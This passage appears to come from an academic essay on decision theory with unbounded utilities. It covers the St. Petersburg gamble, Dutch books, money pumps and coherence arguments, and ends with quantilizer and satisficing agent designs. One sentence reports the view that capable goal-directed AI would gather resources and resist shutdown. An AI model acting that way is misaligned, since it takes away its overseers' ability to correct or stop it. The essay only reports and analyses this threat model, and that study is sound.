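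*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) studies how the fitness of AI programs changes over time and whether their expected utility follows. Its result also requires a bound on utility. If fitness approaches a maximum and the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and continuous, expected utility approaches the average utility at that maximum. Without the bound, a vanishing fraction of programs can prevent this. Suppose that at time t a fraction 1/t of the programs fail catastrophically, each with a utility of −t². Almost every program is eventually as fit as possible, but the failures contribute −t to the average utility, which falls without limit.

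## Rules for choosing when utilities are unbounded

De Blanc lists several changes that would give a universal agent finite expected utilities and suggests that bounding its utility function may be the simplest. Other proposals keep utility unbounded and change the gambles the agent considers, how it compares them, or the numbers it uses to value them.

### A ceiling on utility

The idea of a ceiling on utility is almost as old as the St. Petersburg gamble. The mathematician Cramér wrote in 1728 that a sensible person has no more use for twenty million coins than for ten million, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. If Lin stops caring about money beyond $10 million, her ticket is worth only about $24. Each of the first 23 tosses contributes $1 to the expected value, and all the later tosses together contribute $1.19.

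Cramér also suggested that the value of money might keep rising, but ever more slowly, like the square root of the amount. This makes the original gamble's value finite, but larger prizes make it infinite again. For example, prizes of $4, $16, $64 and so on have square roots of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which match the original prizes. Large enough prizes will always restore the problem unless the value of money has an upper limit.

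The economist Kenneth Arrow held that a rational agent's utility must have an upper limit, and some standard axioms seem to support this. The continuity axiom requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C were infinitely valuable, any chance of getting it would be better than a modest B, so the axiom rules out infinite value for anything, including a gamble. But an agent with unbounded utility can satisfy the axiom for all gambles with finitely many outcomes. It violates the axiom only if the axiom also covers the St. Petersburg gamble, which has infinitely many possible outcomes, and someone who thinks that gamble is worth more than any finite sum has a reason to reject continuity there.

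Utility can also approach a ceiling without reaching it. Suppose n dollars are worth n/(n + 100) to Lin, so every sum is worth less than 1. A guaranteed $100 is worth 0.5, and the ticket is worth about 0.062, the same as a guaranteed $6.57.

This is a sensible attitude to money, but not obviously to lives. An agent that values saving n lives by the same formula would rather save 9,900 for certain than take a 99 per cent chance of saving a billion. It is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because it would refuse that 1 per cent risk however large the prize. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that a ceiling changes an agent's values even in finite cases. The agent can no longer hold that an additional happy life adds the same value however many other people there are.

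Kosonen points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that raising the ceiling on utility makes the agent less timid but brings back the gambles the ceiling was meant to exclude. If each life counts equally up to a ceiling of a trillion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people is worth more than saving 900 for certain.

A ceiling on utility doesn't guarantee a best option. If naming the number n is worth n/(n + 100), the value never reaches 1, but a larger number is always worth more, so the number-naming problem still has no best option. Cramér's flat ceiling does produce best options, but only because the agent stops wanting more at ten million, so every number from there upwards ties for best.

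### Gambles with finite expected value

An agent can keep an unbounded utility function if it considers only gambles in which extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for the expected value to be finite. Suppose a ticket pays 2^n units with probability 3/4^n, for each whole number n ≥ 1. There is no limit to what it might pay, but its expected value is 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + ..., which is 3. Any mixture of finitely many such gambles also has a finite expected value. A mixture of infinitely many may not. For example, the St. Petersburg gamble is a mixture of fixed, finite prizes, but its expected value is infinite. The agent must therefore refuse to rank some infinite mixtures, including those that lead to Christiano's contradictions.

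*Utility need not be bounded* also treats infinite gambles as the source of the trouble. The statistician Leonard Savage gave axioms for deriving an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, and these axioms imply that utility is bounded. The paper argues that this implication comes from a defect in how the axioms handle infinite gambles. Its revised axioms allow every set of preferences that Savage's allow, and also some with unbounded utility.

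This approach is easy to follow if the agent only has to decide which tickets to buy. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone offering the St. Petersburg gamble is lying, since nobody has unlimited funds. But Hájek and Smithson reply that if Lin gives the offer any chance of being genuine, its expected value is still infinite. The prizes could also be something other than money, such as days in Heaven, which don't depend on anyone's funds.

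More seriously, an agent can face something very like a St. Petersburg gamble without buying a ticket, because it can't choose to avoid uncertainty. Ord notes that ordinary uncertainty about how long the future will last can make its expected length infinite. Suppose a forecaster believes that civilisation faces the same risk of ending every year, and that this risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 per cent. There is a 1/2 chance that the risk is between 0.5 and 1 per cent, in which case civilisation lasts at least 100 years on average. There is a 1/4 chance that it is between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent, which gives at least 200 years, and so on. Each of these ranges adds at least 50 years to the expected length, and there are infinitely many of them, so the expected length is infinite. If every year of civilisation is equally valuable, the expected value is infinite too.

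De Blanc suggests that a universal agent might leave some computable environments out of its hypotheses. But if an agent gives an environment zero probability, no observation can raise that probability by ordinary updating. A milder remedy is to give environments lower probabilities the higher their stakes, but an agent that does this only to keep its expected-utility sums finite is basing its beliefs on what it wants.

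An agent may have no best option even when every option has finite expected utility, as in the number-naming problem. *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2025) proves that an agent has a best action under four assumptions. One excludes the St. Petersburg gamble, and another rules out sudden drops in expected utility at a limit, like the one in the waiting problem.

### Stochastic dominance

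An agent can also compare two gambles by their chances of reaching each level of value, without assigning a value to either gamble as a whole. One gamble stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching at least a given level is never lower, and is higher for some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The $2 ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, so it doesn't dominate in the ordinary sense. But both tickets have a 1/2 chance of paying at least $1, and only the $2 ticket has any chance of paying $2, so it stochastically dominates the other.

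Almost all decision theorists agree that an agent should not choose a stochastically dominated option. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, explores the view that an agent may choose any option that is not stochastically dominated.

Under this rule, Lin may take either a St. Petersburg ticket or $100. The ticket has only a 1 in 64 chance of paying at least $100, but it could pay much more. If she can also choose a ticket that always pays $1 more than the ordinary one, the rule permits the better ticket and the $100 but forbids the ordinary ticket. Standard expected utility can't rank one ticket above the other, because both have infinite expected value.

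The rule also works for some gambles with no defined expectation. In the Pasadena game, devised by Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins $2^n/n when n is odd and loses $2^n/n when n is even. The terms of the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. They add up to about 0.69 in this order but half as much in another, and reordering them can produce any total. Nover and Hájek imagine someone writing the payoffs on cards, dropping them and picking them up in a different order. The game is the same, so its value shouldn't change. Tarsney's rule permits choosing either the Pasadena game or a certain $100, but it ranks the Altadena game, which always pays $1 more than the Pasadena game, above the Pasadena game.

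A tiny change to a gamble can prevent the dominance rule from ranking it against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a ticket that pays $1 more than the St. Petersburg ticket unless the first heads comes on toss 100, when it pays $1 less. That outcome occurs only about once in 10^30 games, but it gives the ordinary ticket a higher chance of paying at least 2^100 dollars, so neither ticket dominates the other.

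The philosopher Mark Colyvan would average the difference between the two tickets instead, which favours the altered ticket by almost exactly $1. This method fails when the differences have no average. Suppose one game adds a St. Petersburg ticket to the prize if the first heads comes on the second toss, and another adds it if the first heads comes on the third. The first game is twice as likely to add the ticket, but the average difference between the games is undefined because it includes both an infinite gain and an infinite loss.

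With finite stakes, Tarsney's rule can seem far too permissive. By itself, it doesn't require an agent to prefer a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51 per cent chance of saving ten. Tarsney replies that uncertainty about the rest of the world makes the rule stricter. In one example, the only conscious being in the universe chooses between 100 happy years for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. Neither option dominates the other. Then a box is introduced that will also add a random number of happy or unhappy years, more than 10,000 about half the time. The safe option no longer guarantees a total of 100 happy years, and the gamble gives a higher chance of reaching any given total, so it now dominates.

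Tarsney thinks people who care about the total value in the universe are in a similar position, because they are very unsure how much value it already contains. An agent must be far more uncertain before the rule requires it to accept a tiny chance of an enormous prize, so it is often free to decline. The drawback is that what the agent should do on Earth can depend on how unsure it is about distant galaxies.

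The rule also has trouble when infinite gambles depend on the same coins. In a case that Kosonen takes from Russell, someone tosses a dime until it lands heads and tosses a penny once. If the dime first lands heads on toss n, two ordinary tickets pay 2^n dollars each. Two other tickets pay the same total, but one pays $1 and the other pays the rest, depending on how the penny lands. Each of these has a 1/2 chance of paying $1, a 1/4 chance of $3, a 1/8 chance of $7 and so on. An ordinary ticket has the same chances of paying $2, $4, $8 and so on, so it is better. Yet the two pairs always pay the same total. An agent that follows stochastic dominance must therefore accept that replacing both tickets in a pair with better ones may not make the pair better.

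If we add $1 to each of the penny tickets, they offer the same chances as ordinary tickets, but together they pay $2 more than the ordinary pair. This helps explain a result in Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. They extend de Finetti's theory of coherent betting prices to unbounded gambles, and show that a coherent agent can't always be indifferent between St. Petersburg gambles with the same chances of the same prizes. Stochastic dominance depends only on those chances. Tarsney discusses a closely related case and finds it plausible that averaging two gambles with infinite expectations can produce something better than both.

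The rule forbids every option in the number-naming problem, as does the Dominance Principle of Schervish and colleagues. Tarsney states the rule for finite menus, which always contain an undominated option.

### Surreal utilities

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) keeps expected utility but calculates it with surreal numbers, a larger system than the real numbers. Suppose an agent must choose among three gambles on a coin toss. All three give an infinitely good outcome on heads. On tails, the first gains 10,000, the second gives nothing, and the third loses 10,000. The first is clearly best and the third clearly worst, but all three have the same expected utility under ordinary infinity, because adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves ordinary infinity unchanged.

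The surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway described in the 1970s, avoid this. They include all the ordinary numbers along with infinite and infinitely small ones, and they follow the usual rules of arithmetic. Conway defines each number by a set of smaller numbers and a set of larger ones. Both sets are empty for 0. For 1, the smaller set contains 0 and the larger set is empty. For ω, the smaller set contains every whole number and the larger set is empty, so ω exceeds every whole number. Because the usual rules of arithmetic apply, ω − 1 is less than ω, and ω/2 is smaller still. If the infinitely good outcome is worth ω, the three gambles are worth ω/2 + 5,000, ω/2 and ω/2 − 5,000.

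Surreal utilities can describe an agent that values one thing infinitely more than another and still weighs probabilities. In Chen and Rubio's example, Theresa is 60 per cent confident in Odin and 40 per cent confident in Ra, each of whom offers followers an afterlife worth ω. The expected utility of following Odin is higher by 0.2ω, so no sum of money could persuade her to switch.

Chen and Rubio's theory covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't assign a value to Lin's ticket. Ord uses a related system, the hyperreal numbers, to add up infinitely many terms. Each hyperreal number comes from an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, such as the running totals of a sum. If Lin adds up her ticket toss by toss, the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the ticket's value is ω in Ord's notation. A ticket that always pays $1 more is then worth almost exactly 1 more.

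But Ord adds up a gamble's prizes in order of size, counting $1, $2, $3 and so on, which gives Lin's ticket a much smaller infinite value, about the base-2 logarithm of ω. In this order, the better ticket's running total is behind the ordinary ticket's at every power of 2 and ahead at every other amount from $3 upwards. At $4, for example, the ordinary ticket's total is 2 and the better ticket's is 1.5, because its second prize is $5. At $5 the totals are 2 and 2.75. Which ticket has the higher value depends on which positions in the sequence count, and the mathematics doesn't determine that. Ord treats such comparisons as indeterminate, although the better ticket is certain to pay more.

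Extending utilities to the surreal numbers doesn't supply a best option either. There is no greatest surreal number, because adding 1 to any of them gives a larger one. Hájek raised a related worry, that a salvation worth ω would be negligible compared with something worth ω². Chen and Rubio reply that the numbers only represent an agent's preferences, so the existence of ω² doesn't show that any outcome is worth that much. This is a good reply about salvation, but in the number-naming problem the better options are available to the agent, and relabelling their values doesn't remove them.

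### Ignoring very small probabilities

The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that people should ignore chances of one in 10,000 or less. He observed that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day, which was about one in 10,000. With this cutoff, Lin ignores every outcome after the 13th toss, and her ticket is worth about $13. But people ignoring a risk doesn't show that they should, and a different habit would have given a different cutoff.

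The verdict also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. The chance that the first heads comes after toss 13 is one in 8,192, which is above Buffon's cutoff. Lin must take this chance into account if she treats it as a single outcome, but if she considers each later toss separately, she ignores them all. Adding a million dollars to every prize after the 13th toss would then make no difference to her, although it would raise the average payout by about $122. Sometimes every possible outcome falls below the cutoff, as with the roughly 8 × 10^67 possible orders of a shuffled pack of 52 cards, even though one of them must occur.

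Nicholas Smith holds that each lottery has its own probability cutoff, and that an agent need not consider outcomes less likely than the cutoff. He argues that no decision rule can demand infinite precision. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an agent who is allowed to ignore small chances may still count them and pay a fortune for Lin's ticket. Yoaav Isaacs also showed that Smith's rule, combined with another principle Smith accepts, sometimes leads an agent to take an arbitrarily large risk for an arbitrarily small reward.

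Kosonen describes a version without a numerical cutoff, in which an agent ignores only what it knows will not happen. This helps Lin only if she can know, before anyone tosses the coin, that it won't land tails many times in a row. None of these versions helps with the number-naming problem, because it has no improbable outcomes to ignore.

### The rules applied to three problems

In the table, a dollar is worth one unit of utility, except under the rule that caps utility, where n dollars or n units are worth n/(n + 100). The cutoff for small probabilities is Buffon's, applied to each toss separately.

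| Rule | Name any whole number | St. Petersburg ticket or $100 for certain | St. Petersburg ticket or one that always pays $1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on utility | No best number, but every number above 99,900 is within 0.001 of the ceiling | Take the $100 | Take the better ticket |
| Finite expectations only | No best number | No verdict, because the rule excludes the ticket | No verdict, because the rule excludes both tickets |
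| Stochastic dominance | Every number is forbidden, because the next one dominates it | Either is permitted | Take the better ticket |
| Surreal utilities | No best number | No verdict, because the ticket has infinitely many outcomes | No verdict, for the same reason |
| Ignoring small probabilities | No best number | Take the $100, because the ticket is worth about $13 | Take the better ticket, which is worth about $14 |

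## What coherence arguments show when there is no best act

Most of the rules in the table restrict, adjust or replace expected utility. Coherence arguments are supposed to show that if an agent's choices don't fit expected utility maximization, someone can offer it a series of trades (a money pump) or a set of bets (a Dutch book) that it will accept and that together are certain to leave it worse off.

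Researchers also use these arguments to predict how AI systems will behave. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes an argument that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, meaning it will consistently do whatever makes its favoured outcomes more likely. On this view, capable systems won't throw away things they value, and only expected utility maximizers can be sure of avoiding that. People who accept the argument often add that such systems will gather resources and resist being shut down. But an agent with no best option can't maximize anything, so the argument needs a closer look.

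### What the theorems guarantee

The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences over lotteries. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT), sets out its four axioms. Three are completeness, transitivity and continuity, which rules out infinite differences in value. The fourth, independence, requires that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y, if the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing either way. An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function represents its preferences, meaning that it prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Savage's theorem is similar, but it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

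Neither theorem guarantees that a menu contains a best option. Suppose an agent ranks all lotteries with finitely many outcomes by the expected number of units they yield. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms, and a utility function represents them perfectly, yet it has no best choice in the number-naming problem.

The phrase "acts as if maximizing expected utility" obscures this difference between ranking options and choosing one. Suppose the agent names 1,000. An observer who assumes it took what it liked best will conclude that it likes 1,000 at least as much as 1,001, which is false. Some utility function will fit almost any behaviour, so the observer could construct one that peaks at 1,000. But that function would wrongly predict that the agent would refuse a free swap of 1,000 units for 1,001.

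### How Savage's axioms rule out unbounded utility

Savage's axioms do require utility to have an upper limit, as Peter Fishburn later proved. In Savage's framework, an option is any assignment of outcomes to the possible states of the world, and the agent must rank all such options. The axioms also ensure that the agent can divide the states into events as improbable as it likes. If utility had no upper limit, the agent would therefore have to rank a St. Petersburg gamble, even if no one could offer one.

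To see why this leads to a contradiction, call the gamble G, and let G+ be the same gamble with a slightly better first prize. The axioms require the agent to prefer G+ to G. They also require that the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so unlikely that the agent would still prefer G+ to G if G+'s prizes were cancelled in any one of them.

But G+ has infinite expected utility, and finitely many finite amounts can't add up to an infinite one. At least one of the events must therefore contribute an infinite amount. Cancelling the prizes in that event costs far more than the small improvement to the first prize, so the altered gamble is worse than G. The agent would have to prefer each of the two gambles to the other. (This last step relies on Savage's final axiom, which extends dominance reasoning to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.)

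How much this proves depends on why we accept the axioms. *Utility need not be bounded* points out that preferring Savage's axioms because they imply a ceiling on utility is circular without some other reason to believe in the ceiling. A commenter on *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* objects that the axioms demand consistent preferences over every mathematically possible link between states and outcomes, including physically impossible ones. The reply there is that "physically impossible" usually means extremely unlikely, because we could be wrong about physics, so a theory that covers everything unlikely must cover a very wide range of cases.

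### The Airtight Dutch book

Vann McGee argued for a ceiling in a different way. In 1999 he published what he called an airtight Dutch book against agents with unbounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues retell it using Bill, who values each dollar equally. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill an endless list of bets on when that will happen. These are the first three.

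| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails (probability 0) | $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1 (1/2) | +$1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if it comes on toss 1 (1/2) | $9 if it comes on toss 2 (1/4) | −$2 + $2.25 = +$0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it comes on toss 2 (1/4) | $21 if it comes on toss 3 (1/8) | −$2.50 + $2.625 = +$0.125 |

In each later bet, the possible loss is twice the previous one plus $2, and the prize is twice the previous one plus $3. Every bet has a positive expected value, so Bill takes them all. If the first tails comes on toss 1, he wins $3 on the first bet and loses $4 on the second. If it comes on toss 2, he wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third. If it comes on toss 3, he wins $21 on the third bet and loses $22 on the fourth. If the coin never lands tails, he loses $1 on the first bet. He ends up $1 poorer in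 every case, so Ivan can collect the dollar without tossing the coin.

Bill would have done well to stop early. If he takes only the first three bets, he has a 3/4 chance of losing $1, a 1/8 chance of winning $21 and a 1/8 chance of breaking even, for an expected value of $1.875. The first n bets have an expected value of 2 − 1/2^n dollars, so each additional bet brings that value closer to $2. But the whole list is worth −$1, so the value drops suddenly at the limit, as it does for Eve when she takes every piece of Satan's apple.

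### Whether Bill has done anything wrong

McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must have an upper limit. Without endlessly growing prizes, Ivan could not keep making each bet favourable.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude instead that Dutch books have no force in infinite cases. If Bill faces the bets one at a time and can't bind himself, they excuse him as they excused Eve. This removes an objection to unbounded utility but isn't an argument for it.

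According to *Beyond Finite Additivity*, de Finetti recognised that Dutch book arguments assume that a sum of fair bets is itself fair. He thought this assumption was strictly false, because people dislike risk, but close enough to the truth when an argument needs at most three bets with small stakes. McGee's argument needs infinitely many bets with stakes that grow without limit, so the approximation may not hold there.

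In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky mainly argues that if the payoff of taking every bet isn't the limit of the payoffs of taking finitely many, the rational choice in the infinite case needn't be the limit of the rational choices in the finite cases. He thinks McGee's puzzle is essentially the number-naming problem, since Bill can always improve a finite plan by adding another bet. He also distrusts infinities that nobody has constructed as the limit of finite cases, and compares them to the hidden division by zero in a false proof that 1 = 2. But he doesn't rely on this objection, because he accepts that he might live in an infinite universe.

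In the comments, Neel Krishnaswami replies that Yudkowsky has missed the purpose of the ceiling. With bounded utility, the expected value of the collection of bets equals the sum of their individual expected values, so an agent that judges each bet separately will also be right about the total. Yudkowsky answers that a ceiling would misrepresent what he cares about. He adds that it wouldn't help an agent whose utility can't exceed $1 if someone offered it 50 cents today, 75 cents tomorrow, 87.5 cents the next day and so on.

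Krishnaswami is right about Ivan's bets, but a ceiling on utility gives less protection than McGee needs. Eve's utility always stays between −10 and 1, yet a series of individually attractive offers still ruins her. The ceiling doesn't protect her because expulsion from the Garden isn't a sum of separate losses from each piece of apple. If vulnerability to an endless series of offers proved that an agent's utilities were defective, Eve's bounded utilities would be defective too.

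Yudkowsky also divides the bets into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and finds that the two halves don't add up to the whole. With Ivan's payoffs, the expected values of the odd-numbered bets add up to about $1.67 and those of the even-numbered bets to about $0.33, yet taking both sets loses $1. This happens because neither half has a definite expected value. If we add up the odd-numbered bets toss by toss instead of bet by bet, the running total ends up swinging between about $1.67 and −$1.33 forever.

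Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* also attributes the trouble to a mismatch between the finite collections of bets and the whole, rather than to the number of bets. In Lopez-Wild's version, each bet is worth £1 on average, so the first n bets are worth £n, but all of them together lose £1. This mismatch requires stakes that grow without limit. A theorem by the statistician David Freedman covers infinite collections in which the running total stays within fixed bounds. An agent is exposed to Dutch books of that kind if and only if its probabilities fail to add up properly over infinitely many outcomes.

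Gabriel thought every planet equally likely and accepted Satan's bet on each. His running total stays between −$2 and $1, so Freedman's theorem covers his bets. Arntzenius and colleagues excused him, but Lopez-Wild would say that Gabriel's beliefs are irrational because better ones would have prevented the loss. Lopez-Wild agrees with McGee that "no rational plan of action is available" against bets like Ivan's. That seems too strong, since Bill can refuse every bet or stop after ten, even though no plan is best.

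### A money pump with two decisions

The premise of a money pump argument is that an agent faces a sure loss, and the conclusion is that its preferences are defective. According to *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, the conclusion does not follow if nothing can save Eve from the loss.

A defender of money-pump arguments could restrict the inference to finite series of offers. The standard argument against preferences like Fred's would still work, because three trades are enough to return him to his original meal at a loss. The defender would have to give up McGee's argument against unbounded utility, but could still use another one that involves only two decisions.

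This example builds on Russell and Isaacs's story about Lin. Suppose Lin has a St. Petersburg ticket, and a man who already knows the result offers to tell her what it pays. Once she knows, he will let her exchange her prize plus $100 for a fresh ticket. She can instead pay him $50 at the start to leave without telling her. If she listens, she will hear some finite sum, and she will make the exchange because a fresh ticket minus $100 is worth more to her than any finite sum. But until she hears the result, her own ticket is as good as a fresh one. Listening therefore amounts to paying $100 for something no better than what she has, so she prefers to pay $50 not to be told. She ends up $50 poorer, for certain, than if she had listened and kept her ticket.

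*Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* replies that Lin could commit in advance to keeping her ticket. Commitment also helps in other well-known problems. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if convinced that the traveller will pay once they reach town, when the traveller no longer gains anything by paying. A traveller who can commit to paying gets the ride. If a theory isn't refuted by the need for commitment in such cases, unbounded utility may not be refuted by Lin's need for it.

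This reply is more useful to Lin than a similar one was to Eve, because Lin knows which plan to commit to. She should listen and then decline the exchange, whereas every plan open to Eve has a better one after it. But Lin's commitment would require her to keep a $2 prize when she could have a gamble she values above any sum of money. The post describes commitments as messy, risky and ad hoc, and bounded utility as a safer solution. It also leaves open whether commitment would solve every problem that unbounded utility causes.

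### Options that the agent cannot rank

Coherence arguments face a different difficulty when an agent's preferences are incomplete. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes someone who can't rank a career in law against one in philosophy. Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two holidays would choose whichever one came with an extra $20, but someone who couldn't rank them might still be undecided. No single utility function can represent such incomplete preferences, because it would have to give the two options equal values or one a higher value. Doody notes that theorists, including von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage, have often assumed completeness because it makes the mathematics easier.

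The economist Amartya Sen advises choosing a maximal option when there is no best one. Someone torn between medicine and music may then choose either, but not stay at home. Uncertainty can make it unclear which options are maximal. In a puzzle by Caspar Hare that Doody discusses, a coin toss determines which of two boxes contains a voucher for a skiing holiday and which contains one for a beach holiday. One of the boxes also contains $20. It offers the same chance of each holiday as the other box, plus $20, which seems a good reason to take it. Yet however the coin landed, the agent doesn't prefer what is in that box to what is in the other, because $20 isn't enough to settle the choice between the holidays.

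Jitendranath, in *Optimization and Beyond*, rejects Sen's advice. He argues that an agent who can't compare its options has no rationally justified choice, but an agent with cyclic preferences does, because it can treat the options in the cycle as equally good and pick any of them. Fred may therefore order any of his three meals. This reverses the usual view that cyclic preferences are worse than being unable to compare options. In *Hard choices* (2024), a short policy paper, Jitendranath suggests that institutions should spare people such choices where they can. For example, Harvard's philosophy seminar used to start at five o'clock, when the childcare centres closed, and it changed its arrangements after Robert Nozick walked out of a talk to collect his son from hockey practice.

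Even if Jitendranath is right, Sen's rule still rules out staying at home. Neither proposal helps with the number-naming problem, which has no maximal option and no cycle.

Incomplete preferences also seem to expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose an agent has a Fabergé egg and a dollar, and can't rank a lost wedding album against the egg, with or without the dollar. It may trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg. It has then lost a dollar, although neither trade went against its preferences.

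EJT replies that the agent is free to refuse the second trade. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices, it will never reach a point where every remaining option is worse than something it gave up. The policy therefore never requires the agent to act against its preferences, and it protects the agent from every money pump for completeness.

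*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* raises a difficulty for policies of this kind. The paper considers drinkers who can't rank coffee against tea. Suppose one turns down an excellent coffee for an ordinary tea, and another turns down an excellent tea for an ordinary coffee. Each can now switch to an ordinary cup of the other drink, so both face the same choice between ordinary coffee and ordinary tea. To avoid ending up with a worse drink than they could have had, the first must keep the tea and the second must keep the coffee. If only the options now available can give them reasons, nothing justifies this difference. The paper concludes that an agent who switches and ends up with the worse drink is no less rational for it, and that letting past options count would be the sunk cost fallacy.

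Under either answer, incomplete preferences don't imply irrationality, but EJT's answer is more relevant to predictions about AI. A developer who wants a system to stop wasting money won't care whether the waste is rational. A system that follows EJT's policy avoids the waste while keeping its incomplete preferences.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

EJT also argues that the theorems people cite don't support the argument about AI. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't concern exploitation or dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in 2022, but his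 arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

Gustafsson's argument for continuity is also weaker than the rest because it doesn't produce a sure loss. It shows only that some agents would pay a fixed price, such as a penny, to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. This weakness matters because unbounded utility conflicts with continuity once the axiom covers infinite gambles.

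A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the title is wrong, since the theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence, and that EJT needed a stronger case against completeness and against other possible Dutch book arguments. The complaint about the title is mostly about words. Other defenders have tried to supply a theorem. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) presents one for a world without chance, in which the agent values only the state of the world at some final time. Such a theorem can't cover the waiting problem, which has no final time.

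Capable systems might also remain exploitable in practice. Many successful companies make decisions by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Ann ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cem ranks them Z, X, Y, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Such a cycle does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and controls the right goods, and a rival may find it easier to lie or threaten. Removing every such flaw would also take effort and computing power that developers could use to improve a system in other ways. Grace defends the more modest claim that coherence arguments imply a force pushing AI towards goal-directed behaviour.

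### When every strategy is dominated

A premise of the argument about AI is that a sufficiently capable agent won't pursue a dominated strategy. In the number-naming problem every strategy is dominated, so even the most capable agent can't avoid pursuing one. The link between undominated strategies and expected utility is vacuous here, because no strategy is undominated and none maximizes expected utility. Choosing a dominated strategy in this problem is therefore not evidence about whether an agent's preferences are coherent.

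Money pumps can still test how an agent compares particular options. Suppose an agent prefers 2 units to 1, 3 units to 2, and 1 unit to 3, and will pay a cent for each swap. After three swaps it has what it started with, minus three cents, and the lack of a largest number doesn't justify that loss. The agent can also compare whole plans. Taking all of Ivan's bets loses $1, refusing them all costs nothing, and taking the first ten is worth almost $2. The agent therefore has a good reason not to take them all, even though there is no best number to take.

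A forecaster can therefore predict less from coherence when there is no best option. Someone who knows the utility function of an AI system in the waiting problem can predict that it will prefer acting at step 1,000 to acting at step 100. To predict when it will act, they also need to know its stopping rule, which its utility function doesn't determine.

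## AI agents designed not to maximize

The developers of an AI system can choose its stopping rule. Several existing designs let an agent act without finding a best option, so they may work even when there is none. Researchers proposed most of them for other reasons, such as saving computation or keeping an agent from pursuing a badly specified goal to extremes.

### Plans that are likely enough to work

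Early planning programs searched for a sequence of actions that was certain to reach a goal. When a robot's actions sometimes fail, few plans are certain to work. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) therefore describes a program that accepts any plan whose chance of success reaches a threshold the user sets. The program is called Buridan, after the philosopher associated with the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay.

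In one example, a robot needs to be holding a block. Its gripper starts out dry with probability 0.7. An attempt to pick up the block works 95 per cent of the time if the gripper is dry and 50 per cent of the time if it is wet, so a single attempt succeeds with probability (0.7 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.815. The user has asked for at least 0.9. Trying to dry the gripper first, which works 80 per cent of the time, raises the probability of success to 0.923, so the program accepts that plan.

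The robot could do better by trying again. In this model it can't see whether it is holding the block, and another attempt never makes it drop a block it already has. Two attempts without drying succeed with probability 0.923, three with 0.962, and ten with 0.9997. Each further attempt helps a little, so no finite plan has the highest chance of success, and a plan to keep trying for ever never finishes. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) compares the two approaches and notes that if an agent can't fully observe its situation, the plan most likely to reach the goal can be infinitely long, whereas a threshold lets the agent stop.

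The example also shows that a modest goal doesn't guarantee a best option. The robot's goal is to have only one block, but if it also tries to be as sure as possible that it has the block, it faces the same kind of endless series of better options as an agent that tries to maximize utility.

The robot must be able to reach the threshold. If the user asked for certainty, the program would keep lengthening the plan forever. Checking in advance whether any plan meets the threshold would help, but *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* proves that no algorithm can do this for every planning problem. As Boutilier and colleagues explain, a search can be guaranteed to find a good enough plan eventually if one exists, but it may never end if none does.

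### Choosing at random from the top fraction

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* presents it as a formal version of satisficing. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which might contain the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so if q is 0.1, it picks from the top 10 per cent. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

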